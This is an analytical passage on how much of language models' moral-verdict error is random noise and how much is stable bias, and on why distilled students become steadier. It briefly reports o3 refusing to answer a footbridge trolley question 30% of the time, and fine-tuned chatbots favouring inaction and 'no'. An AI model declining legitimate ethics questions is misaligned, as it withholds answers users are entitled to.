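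Marmor adds that different answers to like cases prove an error only if the reasons determine a single answer. If any sentence from 8 to 12 years is proportionate for a certain armed robbery, one court can impose 10 years and another 12 without either making a mistake. Similarly, if giving the kidney to Patient A and drawing lots are both permissible, a model that recommends each on different occasions hasn't necessarily erred. It has erred if it classifies drawing lots as wrong on one occasion and not wrong on another, unless the case is borderline.

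### When the reference is wrong

In a yes/no case, a wrong reference verdict swaps p and 1 − p. This leaves the variance unchanged, so the whole change in measured error falls on the squared bias. If the reference is wrong with probability e, independently of the generator, the measured error on a case becomes

(1 − p) + e(2p − 1)

The added term is positive when the generator's average accuracy is above one half and negative when it is below, so random mistakes in the reference inflate the measured error of a generator that is usually right. For example, a perfect generator would appear to have 10 points of systematic error if the reference were wrong 10% of the time.

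Mistakes that the reference shares with the generator have the opposite effect. The table shows both for the 100 cases.

| Reference | Measured error | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on every case | 36.5 | 22.5 | 14.0 |
| Wrong on a random 10% | 39.2 | 25.2 | 14.0 |
| Wrong on the 10 cases where p = 0.05 | 27.5 | 13.5 | 14.0 |

In the last row, 9 points of bias no longer show up. A student that learned the right verdict on those ten cases would score zero on them, while the generator would score 9.5, so the test would give a lower score for the kind of improvement it was supposed to detect.

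Land and Bikel looked for wrong labels by finding questions on which stronger models were less likely to agree with the label. GPT-5.4, given the opinions of several strong models, judged that 95% of the 200 questions the method ranked most suspicious had wrong labels. Some errors came from mechanical labelling rules, and others had passed unnoticed from older benchmarks into newer ones. Some flagged questions had no single defensible answer.

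Land and Bikel also found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model, which scores other models' answers, seemed to share the benchmarks' mistakes. It agreed with the detected wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for other reward models. They suggest that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers tuned it too closely to them, but the answers alone can't show which. The benchmarks covered mathematics, science and general preferences rather than moral dilemmas. Using the method on moral verdicts would be risky because it assumes that stronger models are more often right, so if those models shared a moral error, it would flag correct labels as mistakes.

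Shared errors are a particular danger when a model supplies the reference. Kilov and colleagues say that using one language model to judge another's moral sensitivity is like having students mark each other's homework. The same problem arises when survey participants secretly get their answers from a chatbot, and the experimenter may not know that a model was involved.

### Error or a difference in values

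Even a reference free of such mistakes might represent only one reasonable view. Kay argues that sentencing has several goals, including deterrence, retribution and reform, and that judges can legitimately weigh them differently. Two judges who give different sentences for the same crime may both have judged well. Marmor describes a choice between two rulings, one better for economic efficiency and the other better for the environment, where neither is better overall, but they aren't equal either. People can still care a great deal about which ruling a court chooses.

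On this view, a generator that nearly always recommends drawing lots for the kidney puts more weight on equal chances than most of the human participants did. Its recommendation is not an error about whether Patient A deserves the kidney. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026) count moral pluralism among the main challenges in evaluating the moral competence of language models, because people all over the world use the same systems.

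This seems right about the kidney case, but we can't use it to excuse every stable departure from a reference. Kay himself accepts that some criminal sentences are egregiously wrong. A difference in values should also carry over to similar cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually preferred drawing lots, but it favoured the non-smoker when the treatment was hip surgery. Someone who defends this as a matter of values has to name a relevant difference, perhaps that being passed over for a hip operation is rarely fatal, and explain why it should count against the former smoker. Without such an explanation, it is more likely that at least one of the judgments is wrong.

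If most people favor Patient A and a student recommends Patient A more often than its generator did, the student's score against the human majority goes up. Whether it has corrected an error or acquired different values depends on whether the majority was right. The case for correction is stronger if the student also agrees more with references that rest on different assumptions, such as a panel chosen for its range of moral views and a set of cases that nearly everyone agrees on. When reasonable references conflict, describing the student as "closer to the majority" is more accurate than calling it "improved".

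### Is steadiness a moral gain in itself?

A student might treat people more fairly than its generator even if it is right no more often. The argument goes as follows:

1. People whose cases are alike in every morally relevant respect should receive the same treatment.
2. Two people who put the same case to a model in separate conversations are alike in every relevant respect.
3. A noisy generator gives some of these people different verdicts, while a steadier student gives them the same one.
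4. The student therefore treats people better in at least one respect.

The first premise goes back to Aristotle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) explains that some philosophers regard it as a rule of rationality, since it is inconsistent to treat equal cases unequally without sufficient reason. Others regard it as a principle of justice, which requires a justification that the people affected could accept. If two people get different answers only because the model sampled different tokens, the difference is hard to justify to the person who got the worse answer. The second premise is plausible when the text is identical and nothing else about the two people matters.

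*Precedent and fairness*, an article about courts, offers a stronger version. A court is generally as likely to be right about a case today as it was about a similar case in the past, so following the earlier decision doesn't lower expected accuracy, and it may add fairness. The same reasoning applies to a student that picked one of the generator's verdicts at random for each case and then always repeated it. On the 100 cases, its expected accuracy would be 63.5%, the same as the generator's, and everyone with the same case would get the same answer.

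A student that always gives the modal verdict does better overall, but its consistency leaves people who bring one of the 30 cases with a wrong modal verdict no chance of a right answer. *Precedent and fairness* also claims only that treating like cases alike is fair when it means treating them correctly.

The argument's main weakness is that a wrong rule fully satisfies the first premise if it is applied consistently. A model that always ranked patients by social class would treat like cases alike by its own standard of likeness. The encyclopedia's *Equality* entry notes that aristocrats can accept the principle of treating like cases alike as readily as egalitarians, because it is empty until someone specifies which features matter. Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, says that without such a criterion the principle is a largely useless tautology. Peters, in *Foolish Consistency*,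 quotes Thomas Hobbes on judges who discover that they were wrong: "No mans error becomes his own Law; nor obliges him to persist in it."

One can specify the relevant features correctly and still treat everyone badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* distinguishes comparative justice, which depends on how others fare, from non-comparative justice, which depends only on what a person is due. If there are too few honours for all the deserving candidates, giving none avoids unequal treatment but leaves everyone with less than they deserve. The same can happen with moral verdicts. Suppose ten people ask about a case where the generator is right 30% of the time. A student that always gives the same wrong answer treats them equally, but about three of them lose the right answer they would have got from the generator, and the other seven are no better off.

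Reducing noise still has some value when several verdicts are defensible. Marmor thinks uniform decisions can reassure people that prejudice played no part and can help them plan, though he considers the first benefit weak and the second important for taxes but not for punishments. He also gives two reasons for letting courts differ, which are that they can learn from the results and can serve populations with different preferences. Neither reason does much to justify sampling noise, since random draws don't follow anyone's preferences and usually nobody compares the outcomes. In such cases, a student that is more consistent than its generator is somewhat fairer. But this benefit comes from reducing noise, and the student can have it without correcting any systematic error.

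## How much of current models' moral error is random and how much is stable?

The generator in the 100-case example is much noisier than most tested models. If it answered every case three times, it would give conflicting answers on about 42 of them. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran the Reddit dilemmas three times on four models, the share of dilemmas on which a model gave conflicting answers ranged from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek V3.

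These rates limit how much averaging can help. On any case, a single sample differs from the most common verdict no more often than two samples differ from each other. A majority vote over unlimited samples therefore can't raise accuracy by more than the rate at which two runs disagree, which is roughly two-thirds of the three-run figure. The limit is about 2.6 points for GPT-4.1 and 8.9 for DeepSeek V3. The actual gain is usually well below the limit, because voting also removes answers that were right by chance. In the 100-case example, the limit is 28 points and the gain is 6.5.

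Newer models look about as steady. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B, three times with reasoning on and three times with it off (or at its minimum, for Gemini). The yes/no verdict varied between repeats on 0 to 7 scenarios, depending on the model and mode, so averaging could add at most about 5 points. Part of this steadiness comes from the settings, since Madur ran Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen at temperature 0 and the other two at their providers' defaults. Many of the scenarios are also textbook cases that the models have probably seen in training, along with the usual answers.

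### Where the noise is

Noise is concentrated in contested cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva sampled 15 answers to each of 200 dilemmas and measured how widely the answers spread over the five possible verdicts, from 0 (always the same) to 1 (evenly spread). The estimated chance that editing a dilemma's text would change the verdict was 15–25% at a spread of 0.05 and 35–55% at 0.4, depending on the model.

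How much a model's moral verdict varies between runs depends on the case, as the trolley problem shows. In the standard version, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push someone into the trolley's path. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) sent each prompt to four OpenAI models 100 times. When the prompt described the standard case in full, the models endorsed pulling the lever 94% to 100% of the time. In the footbridge case, GPT-4o never endorsed pushing, but o3-mini did so 71% of the time. The larger o3 endorsed it 43% of the time and refused to answer 30% of the time. Both o3 models reason before they answer, so reasoning doesn't guarantee a consistent verdict.

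Himmelreich also found that GPT-4o's answers changed between days. On March 5, 2026, it answered "yes" to a short trolley prompt in 30.3% of 1,000 requests. Nine days later, the same version of the model answered "yes" to the same prompt in 14% of 100 requests. The drop is too large to plausibly be due to sampling error, and the rates were stable within each session. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or servers. A developer who collected all the training verdicts on one of those days would have mistaken that day's rate for a fixed property of the model.

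### Changes to the wording and the instructions

Most experiments on stability change something that supposedly shouldn't matter and count how many verdicts flip. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrite each Reddit dilemma. The surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant sentence. The viewpoint edits retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon. In a separate test on a smaller sample, the researchers changed the instructions, for example by asking for an explanation before the verdict or by moving the instructions into the system prompt, the text a developer supplies apart from the user's message.

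| Model | Three runs disagree | Surface edit | New viewpoint | Explanation first | Instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% |

Surface edits changed 7.5% of verdicts overall, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva consider largely within the models' ordinary self-disagreement. That seems right for DeepSeek V3 but not for GPT-4.1. The flip rate compares one new answer with the most common of three old ones, which on unchanged text would yield fewer mismatches than the first column suggests. For GPT-4.1, noise alone would flip at most about 2.6% of verdicts, but 7.3% flipped. The edits themselves must have had some effect, perhaps because a removed sentence occasionally mattered.

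Changing the viewpoint flipped 24.3% of verdicts, far more than noise could. The flips were also patterned, with models becoming less likely to blame one person and more likely to blame everyone or no one. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten dilemmas and found the core conflict intact in all 100. But a third-person account doesn't read like a request for a forum's ruling, so the models may be responding to the change in genre as well as the change in viewpoint.

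GPT-4.1 was the steadiest of the four models on identical prompts, yet it changed 39% of its verdicts when the same instructions moved to the system prompt. Repeating the original prompt would not have revealed this. The 39% comes from 100 dilemmas, chosen to include equal numbers of four verdicts. This overrepresents dilemmas where the model blamed everyone or no one, and those verdicts change most easily. Content edits flipped more than half of them, compared with 8.9% of verdicts that blamed only the other person. On the full sample of 1,200 original and edited texts, pairs of the three structured sets of instructions produced the same verdict 67.6% of the time on average.

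Removing all the instructions had a larger effect. When models received only the dilemma and replied freely, the share of replies that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Some of that drop may come from sorting free-form replies into five verdicts, since two human annotators agreed on the label for only about 66% of a sample. But a drop this large suggests that a generator would write quite different training data if asked for advice rather than a judgment.

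Madur reports much better stability. In ten scenarios, each phrased two ways, every model gave the same verdict on both phrasings at least nine times, with or without reasoning. Ten pairs are too few to show much, however. A model that contradicted itself on a quarter of all paraphrases would still do this well about 24% of the time. Madur also varied details such as nationality, religion, occupation or criminal history in ten other scenarios. At least one variation changed DeepSeek V3.1's verdict in three of these scenarios without reasoning, and in one with reasoning. Some of these details, such as criminal history, might be morally relevant in some cases.

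*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". A developer who uses the same labels throughout will record such effects as bias rather than random error.

### Irrelevant moods

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) tested models on moral questions preceded by an unrelated passage or picture. The 60 distractors, half texts and half images, were chosen from psychological databases and were pleasant (a picnic), neutral (getting ready for work) or unpleasant (a foul smell). For each multiple-choice question, the researchers read the answer probabilities directly from the model instead of sampling an answer, so the results contain little sampling noise.

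The largest effect appeared in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. In scenarios with a clearly preferable action, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant texts lowered the average probability of following the relevant moral rule by more than 30 percentage points. Pleasant and neutral texts lowered it too, so much of the drop came from having any extra text. Compared with neutral texts, unpleasant ones lowered it by at most a little over 10 points.

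In the four models, unpleasant texts generally led to harsher verdicts on other people and pleasant texts to milder ones. Because the direction is predictable, repeating the question after the same passage can't remove the effect, although averaging over many passages with different moods would cancel part of it. For GPT-4.1, by far the most capable of the four, most effects on judgments of other people weren't statistically significant. The other three had between 3 and 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that usually generate training data have, so the 30-point figure is a poor guide to a typical generator.

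### Doing nothing and saying "no"

The best-known stable errors concern inaction. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares models with people on realistic dilemmas. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four studies. In the first, 285 people from a representative US sample and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 Instruct) answered 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. The second used reworded dilemmas and 474 new participants, and the third used everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit.

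The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who hates their job but helps many people by doing it, where the question can be whether to quit or whether to stay. On questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. A general preference for altruism can't explain that difference.

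The models also tended to answer "no" whatever the question was. When the researchers asked both whether it was wrong to do something and whether it was wrong not to do it, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between "yes" and "no". For the four models the gap ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 to find where these biases came from. The version its developer fine-tuned as a chatbot had both biases. The version before fine-tuning did not, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. This evidence comes from a single family of models, but it suggests that fine-tuning can add systematic error as well as remove it.

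Lee and colleagues measured the preference for inaction on a larger set of 218 pairs of mirrored frames, which includes the injured deer. Their omission bias rate is the share of pairs in which a model answers "no" to both questions, and their action bias rate is the share in which it answers "yes" to both. Their frame-consistent rate is the share in which the model picks the same outcome both times.

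Within the same family, larger models had lower omission bias rates. Llama 3.1's rate, for example, was 49% with 8 billion parameters and 11% with 70 billion. Lee and colleagues later added five models, most of them newer. The table shows these five and the models with the highest and lowest rates among the original eight. The last column is half the share of double answers, which is the lowest possible error if the same outcome is right in both frames.

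| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome | Minimum error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% | 28% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% | 14% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% | 9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% | 7% |

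A model can therefore have a low omission bias rate and still be affected by the frame. Gemini 2.0 Flash has one of the lowest rates in the table, but only because it more often chose to act in both frames. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to both questions in 39 pairs and "yes" to both in only one. As with Gemma, that split is too lopsided for noise alone to explain. Grok answered "yes" to both about as often as "no" to both, and the rates alone don't show whether those answers come from noise or from stable tendencies that differ from case to case.

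The baseline test allowed only "yes" or "no", with no reasoning. When Lee and colleagues asked the eight original models to think step by step first, average omission bias fell from 30% to 14%. But action bias rose from 6% to 14%, so the share of consistent pairs increased by only 8 points and the minimum error fell from 18% to 14%. Asking models to state a moral principle before answering had a similar but smaller effect. Other instructions to deliberate raised omission bias, to 40% when models gave a tentative answer, argued against it and then answered again, and to 57% when they tried to imagine the reversed frame. Lee and colleagues think models may rationalize an early preference for inaction once they have written it down.

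### Moral error or a habit of answering

If a model answers "no" to every question, its verdicts may be poor evidence of its moral views. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated several possible causes of such answers in ten models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, using 20 dilemmas and about 1.35 million requests at temperature 1. Huang asked the models in some prompts whether they approved of a course of action and in others whether they opposed it, and varied whether "yes" or "no" came first. A further set of prompts used the letters A and B instead of the two words.

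The most extreme result came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off. When "yes" was listed first, the model almost always answered "no", whether asked if it approved of a course of action or if it opposed it. As a result, it endorsed a given course 91 percentage points less often when endorsing it required "yes" than when it required "no". Huang attributes 70 of those points to the word itself and 21 to its position, though some of the data for this model were incomplete. When letters replaced the words, the model showed no clear preference for approving or disapproving.

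This error is almost purely systematic. If one of the two courses is right in each dilemma, a model that answers this way is wrong about half the time. With a gap of 91 points, its probabilities must be close to 0 or 1, so the variance can't exceed about 4 points. Sampling each prompt a thousand times would leave nearly all of the error. Asking each question in both forms and pooling the endorsements would at least expose the problem, because the answers to the two forms would cancel out and leave hardly any preference.

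GPT-5.6-Luna, with its reasoning setting at "none", passed the simple comparison of yes/no questions, with a gap of only 8 points, which Huang couldn't distinguish from zero. But when the answers were letters, the model favoured whichever one affirmed the proposition, by 42 points. Sonnet 5 showed the same tendency less strongly. A test that only balances "yes" and "no" would miss this bias and rate Luna among the best models.

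All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed at least one such effect. Huang didn't adjust for the large number of comparisons, so some of the smaller effects could be chance. Reasoning didn't reliably remove the effects, although they were all small for Opus 5 at its maximum reasoning setting.

Huang then let the models state their decisions in their own words and had a separate model classify each one. These decisions largely matched the models' numerical ratings of the same courses of action (median correlation 0.87). The models therefore had fairly stable preferences that the yes/no format had distorted. A generator that writes one-word labels would pass this distortion on to the training data, while one that writes out its advice would probably pass on less of it. Neither measure shows whether the underlying preferences are right.

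### What averaging could remove

None of these experiments measured both random and stable error against an agreed reference verdict, so their relative sizes have to be inferred. Disagreement between models gives a rough minimum for total error. In the Reddit study, pairs of models agreed on 70.8% of dilemmas on average. If each dilemma has one right verdict, at least one model in each pair is wrong on the other 29.2%, so the average error rate is at least 14.6%. Averaging could remove at most about 5.5 percentage points of that, leaving more than 9.

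Madur's results allow a similar calculation with most of the noise removed, because they compare each model's majority verdict over three runs. Without reasoning, all five models agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios. The disagreements on the other 21 imply that at least 27 of the 500 majority verdicts, or 5.4%, were wrong. The true figure could be far higher, since the calculation assumes that the majority of models is right on every scenario, including the 79 where all five agreed.

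If a model rarely changes its answer when a prompt is repeated, averaging its answers can probably add only a few points of accuracy, and most of the remaining error is probably stable. This assumes that the question has a right answer, and it applies only to averages over identical prompts.

The inference is weakest for the contested cases often chosen for moral tests. o3-mini answered "yes" to the footbridge prompt 71% of the time. A majority vote could still raise accuracy on that prompt by about 29 points, or lower it by up to 29 points if pushing is wrong.

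## Why does a student come out steadier than its generator?

Training a student on single samples can have the same effect as taking a majority vote over many samples. Random variation in the labels averages out across similar cases, so the student learns how often the generator gives each verdict. Low-temperature decoding then picks the likelier verdict every time.

### From scattered labels to a fixed answer

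Language models usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each training answer, averaged over the examples. If the generator says "unfair" with probability g and the student gives that word a probability of s, the average loss on the case is

−g log s − (1 − g) log(1 − s)

which is lowest when s equals g. For the kidney case, with g at 0.7, the loss is 0.611 if the student also says 0.7. It is 0.693 at 0.5 and 0.765 at 0.9. Training therefore pulls the student towards the generator's own split, and by itself does nothing to favour the more common verdict.

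Most training sets contain only one or a few verdicts per case, so any single label may differ from the generator's usual verdict by chance. Suppose a set includes 200 dilemmas much like the kidney case, with one label each, and the generator outputs "unfair" 70% of the time on all of them. About 60 cases will be labeled "fair", but nothing in their text sets them apart. The student uses the same weights for all 200, so training it toward "fair" on one case also makes "fair" more likely on the others. Training on those other cases, most of which are labeled "unfair", counteracts that change, and the student ends up near 70% "unfair" across the group. The share of "unfair" labels in such a set would usually fall between 64% and 76%, so the student can learn the generator's tendency fairly accurately without being trained on two verdicts for the same case.

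*How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (Cui and Pei, 2026) works out the cancellation exactly for linear regression, where the student predicts a number from a weighted sum of a case's features. The student's expected squared error has three parts: the gap between the generator's noise-free prediction and the truth, random variation in the truth itself, and the generator's noise multiplied by a factor. On the training cases, that factor is the number of weights divided by the number of cases. With 20 weights and 2,000 cases, the student keeps 1% of the noise but all of the gap between the generator's noise-free prediction and the truth.

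A language model has far more weights than any set of moral cases has labels, so this ratio doesn't apply to it. Whether the student comes out steadier depends instead on whether it learns the shared pattern before it fits the individual labels.

The rest of the student's added steadiness comes from decoding at a low temperature. If the student assigns a verdict a probability of 60%, it will give that verdict 69% of the time at temperature 0.5, 88% at 0.2, 98% at 0.1 and always at 0.

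The generator could also run at temperature 0, and for one-word answers it would be just as steady as the student. But if it reasons before answering, temperature 0 fixes one chain of reasoning, which may lead to a verdict that the generator reaches in only 30% of its sampled attempts. A student trained only on the final verdicts learns how often each one came up across all the attempts, so at temperature 0 it gives the most common verdict. However, the student doesn't reason, so it loses any benefit that reasoning would have brought on new cases.

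A student that also learns to write out the reasoning has the same problem as the generator, plus a second one. In training it continues text the generator wrote, but in use it continues its own, so an early mistake can lead to text unlike any it learned to continue. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) treats this "exposure bias" as a separate part of a student's error.

### Three students on the 100 cases

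Three hypothetical students have all learned the generator's probabilities perfectly on the 100-case example. The first samples its verdicts from those probabilities at temperature 1. The second reports the probability itself, for example "60% unfair", and the third always gives the most probable verdict.

| Student | Accuracy | Squared error | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples a verdict | 63.5% | 36.5 | 22.5 | 14.0 |
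| Reports the probability | (no verdict) | 22.5 | 22.5 | 0 |
| Gives the modal verdict | 70% | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The sampling student reproduces the generator. The other two students match the averaged generator, which can also output either its probabilities or its majority verdict.

The modal student is more accurate than the generator but still wrong on 30 cases, and its squared bias is higher, at 30 instead of 22.5. The student is always right where the generator was right 60% of the time, which removes some bias, but always wrong where the generator was right 30% of the time, which adds more. An experimenter could therefore correctly measure a rise in both accuracy and systematic error.

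Intermediate temperatures give intermediate scores. At 0.5 the student would be right on 66.4% of the cases, and at 0.1 on 69.7%.

### Digits with mostly wrong labels

Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) showed early on, in *Who Said What*, that a network can be far more accurate than its labels. They mainly studied eye disease, where two doctors grading the same photograph agreed only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor grading the same photograph again gave the same grade 70.7% of the time. To test whether such labels limit a network's accuracy, they turned to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with known answers, and changed some of the 50,000 training labels to wrong digits at random. They did this once, before training, so the network could not average out the noise by seeing the same image with several labels.

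The network misclassified 1.01% of the test images when trained on correct labels, 2.29% when half the labels were wrong, and only 8.23% when 80% were wrong.

The right label can be the most common one even when most labels are wrong. If 80% of the labels for handwritten digits are wrong and the mistakes fall evenly on the nine other digits, an image of a 3 has a 20% chance of being labeled "3" and about a 9% chance of getting each other label. With ten digits, the right label remains the most common until 90% of the labels are wrong, but for a yes/no question the limit is 50%, because all the mistakes fall on the one other answer. A generator that was wrong about a moral case 80% of the time would therefore teach its student the wrong verdict.

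Guan and colleagues suggest valuing a noisy label by its mutual information with the truth, which measures how much the label narrows down the right answer. By that measure, one correct digit label is worth about 52 labels that are wrong 80% of the time. For yes/no verdicts, one correct label is worth about two from a generator that is right 90% of the time and about 34 from one that is right 60% of the time. Removing noise in contested cases therefore takes many labels. The measure also gives yes/no labels that are right 40% of the time the same value as labels that are right 60% of the time, even though a student that imitates the 40% labels ends up wrong.

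Guan and colleagues limit their conclusion to random errors. They could guarantee randomness because they introduced the errors themselves, but nobody can guarantee that the errors in a generator's moral verdicts are random.

### Chess models that beat their players

The best-known account of the mechanism is *Transcendence* by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024). They say a model "transcends" the sources it imitates when it scores higher than the best of them, and they prove when low temperature makes this possible.

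They show that a model that fits its data perfectly and samples at temperature 1 can't outscore its best source. Its answer probabilities are the average of its sources' probabilities, so its expected score is the average of their scores, which can't exceed the highest one. At a low enough temperature, the model outscores its best source if and only if it would do so by always choosing its most likely answer.

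The 100-case student meets that condition, since 70% is more than 63.5%. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the condition always holds for a single source that gives the best answer except when it picks at random. On yes/no questions, such a source would be right at least half the time on every case. The result doesn't cover the 100-case generator, because it is right less than half the time on 30 cases.

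Zhang and colleagues trained several small language models (50 million parameters) on the written moves of games from the chess site Lichess. Each model's training data came only from games by players below a certain rating and contained no board positions, rules or assessments of the moves. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 when run at a temperature of 0.001. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not clearly outperform those players.

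In 100 games played by the first of these models, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its average chance of winning, as estimated by the chess program Stockfish, from 37.8% to 40.0%. The gain came from a few positions, in some of which the improvement was more than 5 points. The model also chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. A lower temperature makes the model choose the most common move in a position more often, and that move usually isn't a blunder because weak players blunder at different moments.

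Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed because its players varied too little. They liken a 1000-rated player to "a noisy 1500 rated player", but say the same relationship doesn't hold between 1500 and 2000. The difference there would be mostly knowledge that the weaker players all lack, which a vote among them can't supply. As evidence, they found that players' moves in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose.

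This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. There were only three groups of players, and the measurement left out most of the middlegame, where nearly every position is unique. A wide spread can also mean players chose different good moves. All three models ended up near 1500, which could also happen if a model of this size, playing from text alone, couldn't play much better, whatever data it was trained on.

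Critics have objected that "transcendence" is a grand name for an ordinary averaging effect. They compare it to Francis Galton's observation that the average of many guesses at the weight of an ox beats most of the individual guesses. Programmable Mutter's *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*, a newsletter article that admires the work, makes the same comparison. Zhang and colleagues largely agree, and write that the effect is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

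The criticism seems right. The chess models also show that averaging works without repeated votes on the same position. After about 15 moves almost every position is new, so the model must have pooled what players did in similar ones. Much simpler statistical models of clinicians had already shown something comparable.

Unlike distillation, chess also has thousands of sources. In a blog post with the same title, Zhang and Malach (2024) describe two experts who each usually choose a bad move, but not the same one. If each picks the right move 40% of the time and a favourite wrong move 60% of the time, their average gives the right move 40% and each wrong move 30%, so a student trained on both always picks the right move at a low temperature. A single generator doesn't provide this variety of errors. A second generator wouldn't help in the same way on a yes/no case, because two generators that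 are usually wrong about it must usually give the same wrong answer.

### Tests on language models

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the same idea on GPT-2, an early language model, using linked facts about fictional people and places. Simulated experts each knew a fixed share of the facts and held randomly chosen false beliefs about the rest. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, the trained model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1 it stayed close to the experts' own level. As with the digits, the wrong answers were scattered over many alternatives, so 20% was enough to make the right answer the most common. The results confirm that the mechanism works in language models, but they can't show how often errors in real training data are independent, because the experiment made them independent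 by design.

Wang and colleagues trained models on the majority answer among 32 of their own samples, so the errors in the training labels were the models' own. The accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B rose from 43.1% to 53.0% on one set of competition mathematics problems and from 74.0% to 80.3% on another. Each accuracy was averaged over 32 samples at temperature 0.8, so answering more consistently was enough to raise it. A smaller model that they followed through training improved mostly on problems that a majority of its original samples had already solved, though it occasionally solved others. On one of the six benchmarks, two of the five models collapsed before training ended.

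The most direct evidence comes from *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, November 2026), which trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". In one version, training rewarded the answer that most of the untrained model's 32 samples had given, and rewarded abstaining where the samples disagreed. With no answer key and no judge, these students came within 0.2 points (out of 100), on average, of students trained with the answer key.

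On new questions, even students trained with the answer key did no better than the untrained model did when it answered each question 32 times and abstained where its answers were most divided. A well-informed grader's knowledge added about one correct answer per hundred questions. Training had mostly compressed a 32-sample vote into a single answer, as one would expect if the gain were noise reduction.

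Both experiments used rewards or preferences rather than plain imitation. This training favoured the common answer, so the students became steadier even without a lower temperature. Reinforcement learning of this kind also tolerates considerable random error. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that a model still learned well from about 1,200 mathematics problems when 60% of the answers were wrong. When 90% were wrong, it did worse than a model trained on one problem with a correct answer.

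These experiments concern facts and mathematics, where wrong answers can be spread across many alternatives. The mechanism should carry over to moral verdicts wherever the generator favours the right one, but with only two options, that means giving the right verdict more than half the time. It also depends on which cases the student treats as alike, because two dilemmas can share almost every word and still differ in the one detail that matters morally.

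### Single samples, votes and probabilities

A developer can train the student on one sampled verdict per case, the majority verdict from several samples, or the generator's full probabilities. The table shows the expected accuracy on the 100 cases for a student that learns the generator's underlying tendency perfectly and for one that memorises each label.

| Training labels | Learns the tendency, temperature 1 | Learns the tendency, temperature 0 | Memorises the labels, temperature 0 |
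|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 63.5% | 70% | 63.5% |
| Majority of 3 | 66.0% | 70% | 66.0% |
| Majority of 11 | 66.6% | 70% | 66.6% |
| Full probabilities | 63.5% | 70% | 70% |

If a student learns the generator's tendency and runs at temperature 0, training it on single samples or on full probabilities gives the same final result. The average cross-entropy is also the same, because a sampled label equals the generator's probability on average. The type of label matters when data are limited, when the student memorises, or when it will run at a higher temperature.

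Averaging k samples per case reduces the noise to 1/k of its original size. Cui and Pei prove this for linear regression and show that the disagreement between separately trained students falls at the same rate. Their experiment with language models agrees only in part. They trained DistilGPT2 on a larger model's answers to biomedical questions, and the similarity of its answers to the correct ones rose from 0.319 with one answer per question to 0.353 with five. But the variance between students also rose, from 0.015 to 0.017.

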